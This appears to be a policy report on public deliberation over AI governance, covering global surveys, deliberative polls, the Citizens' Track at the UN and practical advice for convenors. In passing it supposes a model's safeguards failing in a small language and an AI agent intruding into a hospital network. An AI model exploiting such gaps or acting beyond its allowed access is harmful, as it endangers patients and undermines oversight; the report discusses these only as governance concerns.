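Meta held a "deliberative poll" with Stanford University in October 2024. In this kind of poll, people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that participants considered 19 proposals for how AI agents should behave. People from the five countries met separately, so Nigerians and Indians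 did not hear each other's arguments.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had interviewers telephone people for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered countries with 63% of the world's population.

| | Global Dialogues | Meta and Stanford forum | UNDP survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Seven rounds by the end of 2025, then an eighth | October 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
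| People | About 1,000 in each round | About 900, and a control group of about 1,000 | About 1,000 in each country |
| Countries | Roughly 55 to 65 in each round | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye | 21, including Comoros and Fiji |
| Languages | Seven | Arabic, English, Hindi, Turkish | 36 |
| Method | Online survey with voting on others' answers | Briefing, discussion and two questionnaires | Mostly telephone interviews |

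### What people said about the risks

Participants in the Global Dialogues worried most visibly about work and children. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 87% feared that children would come to depend on it emotionally. Yet 53% thought AI would make their community better off, while 23% expected the opposite. Participants trusted AI chatbots (55%) more than the companies that make them (34%).

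The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that sub-Saharan Africans were the most hopeful about AI in the eighth round, with 80 per cent thinking its benefits were likely to reach their region. They also named obstacles, including products that do not fit local culture and poor support for local languages. These obstacles are close to what African researchers call deployment risk.

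In the Meta forum, participants liked AI agents but wanted to control them. They were less comfortable with an agent that worked without showing them what it was doing, and preferred one that asked questions before acting. Stanford found something similar in November 2025, when it gathered 503 people from India and the United States for a forum that Meta, Microsoft and four other companies supported. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but were more willing if a person had to approve the final step.

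The participants who wanted a human to approve an AI agent's actions were thinking about shopping and appointments. But human approval is also a common demand in frontier AI safety, so everyday worries may be closer to extreme ones than they look. The organisers asked mainly about products and daily life, and the published results include very few questions about AI that escapes human control or helps build weapons. The results therefore give little support to claims that people in the Global South do, or do not, care about frontier risk.

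Respondents to the UNDP survey were much less worried about jobs. Half thought AI could automate their work, but six in ten expected it to create new opportunities and only 13% expected it to cause job losses, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*. In countries with low or medium human development, 70% expected AI to make them more productive.

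The questions differed, so the 13 and 55 are not directly comparable. The two surveys also reached very different people. About 20% of UNDP's respondents used AI, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025). In the eighth Global Dialogue, more than half used it every day, both at work and in their personal lives. Use grew between the two surveys, but that growth alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Recruitment probably contributed too, since people who earn money from online questionnaires have probably also tried a chatbot.

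### How far a thousand people can represent the world

The Collective Intelligence Project has called its participants "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield, who works there, and Konya, who co-founded the company whose software it uses, tested this. They compared each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population:

score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring minus signs)

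A perfect match scores 1. If 80% of a sample lived in cities, compared with 58% of people worldwide, the sample would have 22 percentage points too many city people and 22 too few rural people, and would score 0.78. Organisers would have to replace 22% of the sample with rural people to get a perfect match.

The first seven Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for representativeness by gender, but averaged only 0.34 when Hadfield and Konya combined country, gender and age. They rate any score below 0.4 as poor. A sample of a thousand people cannot get a perfect score, because there are about 2,700 combinations of country, gender and age, but the best possible sample of that size would score 0.79.

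Analysts can partly correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the answers of people from underrepresented groups. This makes the result less precise, because a few people's answers then count heavily. Hadfield and Konya calculate that a typical round, after this correction, is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. The margin of error is then about seven percentage points either way, compared with three for a random sample of 1,000.

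In the eighth round, 52% preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39% a future with a guaranteed income. If that round was as lopsided as the earlier ones, chance alone could produce a lead of about 13 points, so the result is weak evidence of what the world prefers. National figures are even less reliable, because the round had only 1,041 participants in 64 countries, an average of 16 per country.

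The two researchers deserve credit for publishing an unflattering result about a project they were involved in. The World Values Survey, which interviews tens of thousands of people face to face or by other traditional methods, scored even lower on the same combination because it covers fewer countries, though it is far more precise about those it covers.

### The Citizens' Track on AI Governance

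Organisations that run such exercises have been trying to get the UN to listen to them. *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (Davies and Colom, October 2025) called for a permanent way to bring the public into the new UN meetings. The Citizens' Track on AI Governance, a coalition promoting this idea, launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026 at an official side event of the Global Dialogue.

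Its founding paper has four authors, from four British organisations: Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Sheffield and the Iswe Foundation, which helps run the Global Citizens' Assembly. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists the sources of initial funding as the university, the Swiss foreign ministry, AI Collaborative and a research symposium on public participation in AI.

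The coalition also published a collection of more than 80 exercises in which the public discussed AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 people per exercise, far more than an assembly of 100, so big online consultations must account for most of the total.

The main idea is a "docking point", a fixed place in an official process where decision-makers hear and consider what public assemblies have concluded. It could be a slot on the main programme or a chance to comment before the agenda is final. As Davies explains in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, this would link small community meetings to global ones. Davies's submission to the UN made several requests of the Global Dialogue:

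- Ask the UN Scientific Panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.
- Name the questions that need public discussion, and invite people everywhere to hold assemblies that report to the 2027 meeting.
- Give speaking time to people who took part in earlier assemblies, and set up video links with current ones.
- Let affected communities help check whether governments and companies keep their promises.
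- Track how public contributions changed the discussion, and tell the public.

No official body has publicly agreed to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a running record of the project, lists workshops, papers and an exhibition stand but no such promise. The Swiss government is probably the best prospect, since its foreign ministry co-hosted the first planning workshop and Switzerland will host the 2027 AI summit. But agreeing to respond publicly to an assembly of a hundred people is much harder than funding a proposal.

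Connected by Data (2026) also reported at the end of July that the coalition had no dedicated budget for its next steps. Davies was planning a small delivery team and hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Global Dialogue, which is now five months away.

More than 50 people joined the planning workshop, and some had doubts about the project. Connected by Data records that participants disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. An assembly in northern Kenya that drew names from the electoral roll, for example, would miss the refugees there. Others feared that only people with time, money and an existing interest would take part, and some distrusted the UN.

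### Five models of global deliberation

The coalition builds on *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 report that Davies co-wrote. The report set out five models, which differ a good deal in what they offer a small or unrecognised polity.

**A public review of summits and scientific reports.** A panel follows an official meeting, questions people who took part and publishes its own conclusions. Connected by Data did this over four days with members of the British public at the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Davies and Colom also suggest letting members of the public sit in on the meetings and report what they hear. A review is quick and cheap, but it comes after others have chosen the subject.

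**An independent global assembly** of 100 people chosen by lottery gives every person an equal chance of being selected and allows people from different countries to change one another's minds. But it is expensive and leaves out most countries.

In a **distributed dialogue**, organisers publish questions and materials, and local groups anywhere can hold their own meetings. In 2025 the British education department commissioned one on AI in schools. Teachers held discussions with more than 1,000 students in six weeks, and Davies reports that the results led to changes in government standards. Because groups choose whether to take part, their combined votes do not measure world opinion.

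Online collective intelligence uses software to collect statements from thousands of people and find those that different groups agree on, much as the Global Dialogues do. It is fast, and organisers can repeat it every few months, but it depends on internet access.

**Adding AI to other deliberations.** An assembly already meeting about water, for example, could spend a day on data centres. This costs little and reaches people who would not sign up to talk about AI, but a single day leaves little time for anything technical.

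For Barbados or the Sámi, distributed dialogues look like the best of the five. Both could take part without being selected by lottery, meet in their own language, and add a question the organisers left out. The Sámi parliaments could hold a meeting without waiting for Norway, Sweden or Finland to agree.

### Objections and replies

Whoever pays for an assembly or survey usually chooses the question. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned public deliberations (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*). In its 2024 forum, Meta asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Participants could ask for more privacy, but they had little opportunity to say that they did not want such agents at all.

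After the forum, more participants also thought AI had a positive effect on their lives. The share rose from 77% to 89% in Nigeria and from 71% to 83% in India, but hardly changed in South Africa, from 63% to 64%. The Nigerians and Indians may have learned something true about AI, or the briefing may have been too favourable to it. Comparison with the control group cannot show which, because its members neither read the briefing nor joined the discussions. A better test would be to give two groups briefings by different authors, one of them a critic of the company, and compare the results.

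Organisers reply that outsiders check the material. For the 2025 forum in India and the United States, reviewers from rights groups and two Indian academic institutions vetted the briefing for accuracy and balance. This guards well against slanted answers but does little to broaden the questions participants are asked. Letting them choose part of the agenda would help more with that.

Another complaint is that online exercises miss people without an internet connection, who may have the most to lose from a welfare algorithm they never see. UNDP partly addressed this in its survey by interviewing 1,002 people in Comoros and 1,003 in Fiji, mostly by dialling numbers at random or meeting quotas for age, gender and education. But a short phone call leaves no time for discussion, and it still misses people without a phone. An assembly with local hosts can include these people and give them time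 for discussion, though only a few can take part at once.

Repression is harder to deal with. Saudi participants in Meta's forum could probably speak freely when they discussed how much an AI agent should remember about its user, but a video discussion of police surveillance would put them at risk. An anonymous survey is safer, but people who doubt its anonymity will give answers that won't get them into trouble.

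The most serious objection is that nobody has to use the results. The Global Network Initiative points out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. A public assembly that reports to it is therefore advising a meeting that can only advise governments.

Some organisers look for an audience before they start. The Collective Intelligence Project ran earlier assemblies with "committed audiences", including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which promised to take the results into account. Meta said in 2025 that it would publish more about how it used its forums' results, and Stanford planned calls to tell past participants what had come of their advice, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. An institution can easily keep a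 promise to consider advice without changing anything. The British school exercise went further, probably because the department that asked the students also wrote the standards.

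## How to run an engagement that changes decisions

A laboratory, safety institute, ministry or research group that brings together participants from politically weak countries and peoples may control the decision they want to change, as the British education department did.

Participants can attend and speak without changing the decision. A convenor can make attendance possible by paying for travel and a venue, but to give participants influence it has to give up some control.

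### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, complained that officials hid the question of power behind phrases such as "citizen involvement". Her *Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranked public programmes on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. Apart from Te Hiku Media, the AI examples here are invented.

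| Rung | Arnstein's category | What it could look like in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Te Hiku Media owns its language tools and decides who may use them |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Patients' groups hold most seats on a board that approves medical models |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | An institute and patients' groups negotiate a testing standard, and both must agree to it |
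| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two patients join a committee on which developers can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | An institute invites comments on its draft |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A company explains a model after deciding to release it |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | A ministry answers complaints about a welfare algorithm with a course on trusting AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | A company lists respected Africans as advisers but never asks their advice |

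Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. A programme's rung is also an imperfect guide to its results. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, but it changed the plan. A convenor therefore does not have to hand over the whole decision, as long as it can show what changed.

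Many convenors could not do this. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI initiatives on the middle rungs of the ladder of participation, because they consist of user surveys, one-off consultations or transparency reports that give nobody a right to influence anything. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement makes a project look fairer than it is. They observed that when cities require workshops before granting building permits, experts may hold them and ignore what people say.

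Better records may not solve the problem. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American public-sector technologies. They argue that officials record what fits their forms, such as attendance figures and suggested improvements, and lose the objection that the system should not exist. They cite Detroit's facial recognition programme as a fully documented process that changed nothing. That is probably too strong, since the city's police board banned facial recognition on live video in 2019. But the city kept the technology, and a tally of "comments received" would not show how many people wanted it gone.

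### Choose a decision that is still open

Colombia's science ministry released a draft AI roadmap on 27 January 2024, opened a public consultation two days later and closed it on 6 February. It published the final version six days after that, on 12 February, which left time to correct wording but hardly enough to reconsider a national plan. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that 73 people took part. The ministry told the two researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

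Before inviting anyone, a convenor should write down the options, who will choose between them and when, and what evidence would change that person's mind. If nobody can think of such evidence, the decision is closed.

When a laboratory involves people in a project also matters. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects in which the people affected had a documented way to influence decisions. They most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. People who first see a finished model can still affect its safeguards, the languages it is tested in and perhaps its release date, but it is too late for them to have much influence on the training data.

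A decision can also be made earlier than outsiders expect. The UN will review its Global Digital Compact in 2027, and Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, writes that the review's scope is still open. A wide scope would let governments judge all the competing AI arrangements against one set of expectations, while a narrow one would limit them to checking progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker thinks the scope may be settled before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January, so a research group that wants Caribbean or Sámi views to count should be gathering them now.

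### Let participants amend the agenda

Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods in the 1960s repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein explained that most of them did not know what else was possible. If they had known that free health insurance was an option, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A laboratory that asks people in Lodwar to choose among four safeguards will get a similarly clear but misleading answer if they want a clinic that does not use its model.

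Organizers should send out the first agenda as a draft, with some time left empty for participants' own items. They should list "Do not deploy this" as an option from the start.

In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) count the attention to human rights at the UN's Global Dialogue as a major success, and note that civil society had pressed for it in the consultations. This is some evidence that civil society had influence, but it is weaker than it looks. The General Assembly had put human rights on its list of subjects in August 2025, before the consultations began, so civil society may have kept the subject prominent, but the consultations did not put it on the agenda.

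### Pay for preparation as well as travel

Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about where to put six playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The city proposed four for the white part and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that a fairer division was affordable, but the residents had no adviser of their own to tell them so.

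A delegate facing a frontier company's engineers is in much the same position. Ten days of paid preparation at $150 a day would cost $1,500, about a third of the price of a trip to Geneva. Officials who cannot accept a fee could instead get help from a technical adviser they choose themselves.

MAP-AI, a joint project of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, combined travel funding with preparation. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that the project paid for about four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel to New Delhi. In the months before, the project had held preparatory meetings in Buenos Aires, New Delhi, Barcelona and Geneva. Nobody seems to have compared these experts with people who received only travel funding. The project's own leaders were among those who concluded that civil society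 had little effect on the summit's outcomes, so preparation probably achieves little when the hosts have not opened the decision to outside influence.

### Share evidence early and in the right languages

In 2024 a US agency asked the public about the risks of openly available AI models. Aaronson and Moreno counted nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and people had five weeks to reply. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused. In a consultation in Colombia, one respondent had trouble even finding the draft.

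Newcomers need a short paper that states what the convenor has already decided, what is still open, what the evidence is and where experts disagree. Eight weeks is a reasonable minimum for a group that has to consult its members, and many Indigenous peoples will need longer. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* describes a submission in which the Tech Global Institute wanted developers to disclose how often their models fail in each language. The figures for Turkana would make a good opening page for a discussion with its speakers.

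Even people who care about participation can be slow to translate. In April 2024 a meeting in Brazil, NETmundial+10 (2024), adopted the São Paulo guidelines for running fair discussions of internet policy. A book with the text in all six UN languages and Portuguese came out in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Book Launch Netmundial+10 Statement in the 6 UN Languages* (2025). Fourteen months is acceptable for a reference work, but a draft standard would be final by then. It is better to send out a machine translation in the first week, after a fluent speaker has checked the important terms.

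### Discuss in mixed groups

If officials, companies and community groups each meet separately, nobody has to answer anyone else's objections. Hickok and colleagues found this separation at every AI summit and recommend "mingled tracks", in which all three groups deliberate together. Five civil society coalitions similarly complained in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly at the Global Dialogue.

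Small groups seem to work better than large halls. In *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes*, Mosquera (2026), who heads an Ecuadorian organisation and spoke on a main panel in Geneva, describes the exchanges at small tables at side events as the richest. Camelli and de Mooij had advised the UN to replace scripted statements with a few specific questions and short replies, and to take advantage of the fact that nobody was negotiating. These are informed opinions, and no one has measured whether mixed tables lead to different decisions.

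Some people still have more power than others in a mixed group, and a company's lawyer can dominate a table of eight as easily as a hall. To limit this, a convenor can have the less powerful participants meet alone beforehand, let them speak first in the mixed group, and ask everyone not to reveal who said what.

### Answer each proposal in writing

A written answer forces somebody to read the proposal and give a reason, and it gives the proposer something specific to dispute. The convenor can publish a table listing each proposal, the answer (adopted, partly adopted, deferred or refused), the reason, and where any change appears in the text.

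Australia came fairly close after its 2023 consultation on responsible AI. The government received 510 submissions and five months later published a response that matched public concerns to planned measures. It replied to points from a large software company and an anonymous individual, among others, and set up a temporary expert group in response to calls for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still do not call the government responsive, because they do not think the comments really changed its policy. That judgement seems harsh given the expert group, but the group stopped work in September 2024.

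AI companies can also explain how they used public input. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then adopted some changes to its published rules, deferred others and set others aside. According to the website LLMBase, participants supported letting the models write more political content tailored to particular readers, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Explaining a refusal is more useful to participants than saying in general terms that the company listened.

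The work is manageable. At 20 minutes each, 510 submissions would take one person 170 hours, or between four and five weeks. Convenors also start with little public trust. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which, on average, only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation, though this figure doesn't show that written answers would raise trust.

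### Keep the relationship going

Models change after release, and a safeguard that Hausa speakers helped design may stop working in the next version. The people who noticed the original problem are the most likely to notice if it returns, but they need someone to report it to. A convenor should name a contact person, set a date for reporting on what it has done, and budget for at least one more meeting.

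Since New Delhi, MAP-AI has held a meeting in Geneva the day after the Global Dialogue and, in October 2026, published an open letter from 80 organisations and individuals, according to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)*. This keeps a network working together ahead of the 2027 meetings, though whether it will change them is unknown.

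### Two sets of recommendations

After the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance published *From Delhi to Geneva*, which contains ten recommendations for future AI meetings. The São Paulo guidelines are older and more general, with thirteen principles and twelve steps. They drew on 154 written contributions and a two-day meeting.

| Subject | New Delhi recommendations (2026) | São Paulo guidelines (2024) |
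|---|---|---|
| Timing | Regular consultations on a public timetable | A timeline that marks the chances to take part |
| Agenda and drafts | A formal way to contribute to both, such as working groups | Contributions at every stage, from agenda to draft text |
| Use of contributions | Published summaries of how they affected decisions | Reports on how organisers considered them, with reasons |
| Help for weaker participants | Visa and travel support, and consultations at existing events in the Global Majority | Training, resources, and ways to take part in languages other than English |
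| Disagreement | No specific step | A record of dissenting views, ways to settle conflicts, and a chance to react to the outcome |
| Follow-up | A review of past commitments | Deadlines for carrying out decisions, and monitoring |

The New Delhi list and the São Paulo guidelines agree on nearly everything except how to handle disagreement. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the New Delhi list recommends learning from the São Paulo guidelines and both come from circles that favour wide participation. Neither text offers evidence that organisers who follow its steps make different decisions. The New Delhi list is better on how to get people to the meeting, while the São Paulo guidelines are better on what to do when some participants dislike a draft, which is when a weak participant most needs a procedure.

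### How to measure influence

The simplest way to see what participants changed is to compare the draft from before the engagement with the final text, list the differences and find out who asked for each one. Before opening any comments, the convenor should save a dated copy of the draft and a list of the changes it already plans to make. Otherwise it may credit participants with its own ideas.

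Suppose the drafters of the imagined standard for testing medical models receive 30 different proposals, ten from developers and twenty from clinics and patients' groups.

| | Developers | Clinics and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals made | 10 | 20 |
| Proposals that appear in the final text | 6 | 8 |
| Those the drafters had not already planned | 5 | 4 |
| Those that also change what somebody must do | 4 | 1 |

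The drafters adopted eight of the twenty proposals from clinics and patients, but four of those were already in their plans and three changed only the wording. That leaves one proposal, or 5%, that made a substantive change they had not already planned, compared with 40% of the developers' proposals. The drafters could still truthfully say in a press release that they had adopted more proposals from clinics and patients than from developers.

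Counting the changes each group won can also understate its influence. If the patients' one success is a duty to test in every language that a clinic's patients speak, it may be worth more than all four of the developers' changes. But one of those four might exempt languages with fewer than five million speakers. Turkana has about a million, so its speakers would lose the testing that the patients had won. Somebody has to read the whole text and work out how it now affects each group.

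To trace a change to its source, each proposal needs a number that stays with it through every draft. If a clinic and a developer asked for the same thing, the record should name both, and the drafters should say which argument persuaded them. The drafters may misremember or prefer to credit the clinic, so an outsider should check a few cases against emails and meeting notes.

A change made on paper also has to be made in the software. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" to help with this. Suppose a nurse reports that a model has mistranslated a prescription. The ledger would link the report to the correction and to a test that the model failed before the correction and passed afterwards. Developers would rerun the test on every new version. Contributors could earn money while their tests remained useful, and community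 representatives could have the power to pause a feature. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects and has not yet evaluated it in real use.

Pandey and Saxena's criticism applies to all these methods. A group that wanted no AI in its clinics would score zero if the drafters wrote a careful standard for AI in clinics, and its members might not appear in the table. The record should include a separate line for people who rejected the whole project, with their reasons and the convenor's reply.

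### What it costs

A consultation with eight weeks for reading, two for meetings and four for answers and redrafting takes 14 weeks. That is acceptable for a standard that will last for years, but a company that releases models every few months will not wait that long before each release. It can instead consult once a year on the rules for judging when a model is ready, then apply them to each release.

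Engagement also burdens participants. Arnstein quotes a woman who had answered too many surveys: "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions". She added that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing did not get done. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described being "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeated silence from officials is a separate harm from the one the technology does. Convenors can spare people some of this by reading what they have already written. A laboratory that wants to know what African language researchers think about testing should start with the submissions to the Global Dialogue.

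An invitation also raises expectations. If a ministry asks nurses whether to buy a model and then buys it against their advice, the nurses may be angrier than if it had never asked. The ministry can reduce this risk by saying at the start what is already fixed and who will make the final decision.

Sensitive findings are the hardest problem to manage. Suppose testers discover that a model's safeguards fail in one small language. Its speakers could help fix the problem, but attackers would learn from a public report which language to use. The convenor could brief a few speakers in confidence, pay them to help with the repair, and agree on a publication date, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Without a date, secrecy can become a way to avoid embarrassment. The convenor could tell everyone else what kind of failure the testers found without revealing the language or the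 prompts.

### When not to consult

If the decision is final, the convenor should announce and explain it. Informing people is a weak form of participation, but it is more honest than asking for advice that nobody will use, and it leaves people free to spend their time on a protest or a lawsuit.

Consultation should also wait in an emergency. If an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, the company should shut it down first, then immediately announce a date for consulting the people affected about its response. A convenor should also wait if speakers could face arrest and it has no safe way to hear them, or if it has no money to respond to their submissions. If a people has already refused to hand over its recordings, asking again with more persuasive material pressures them rather than consulting them.
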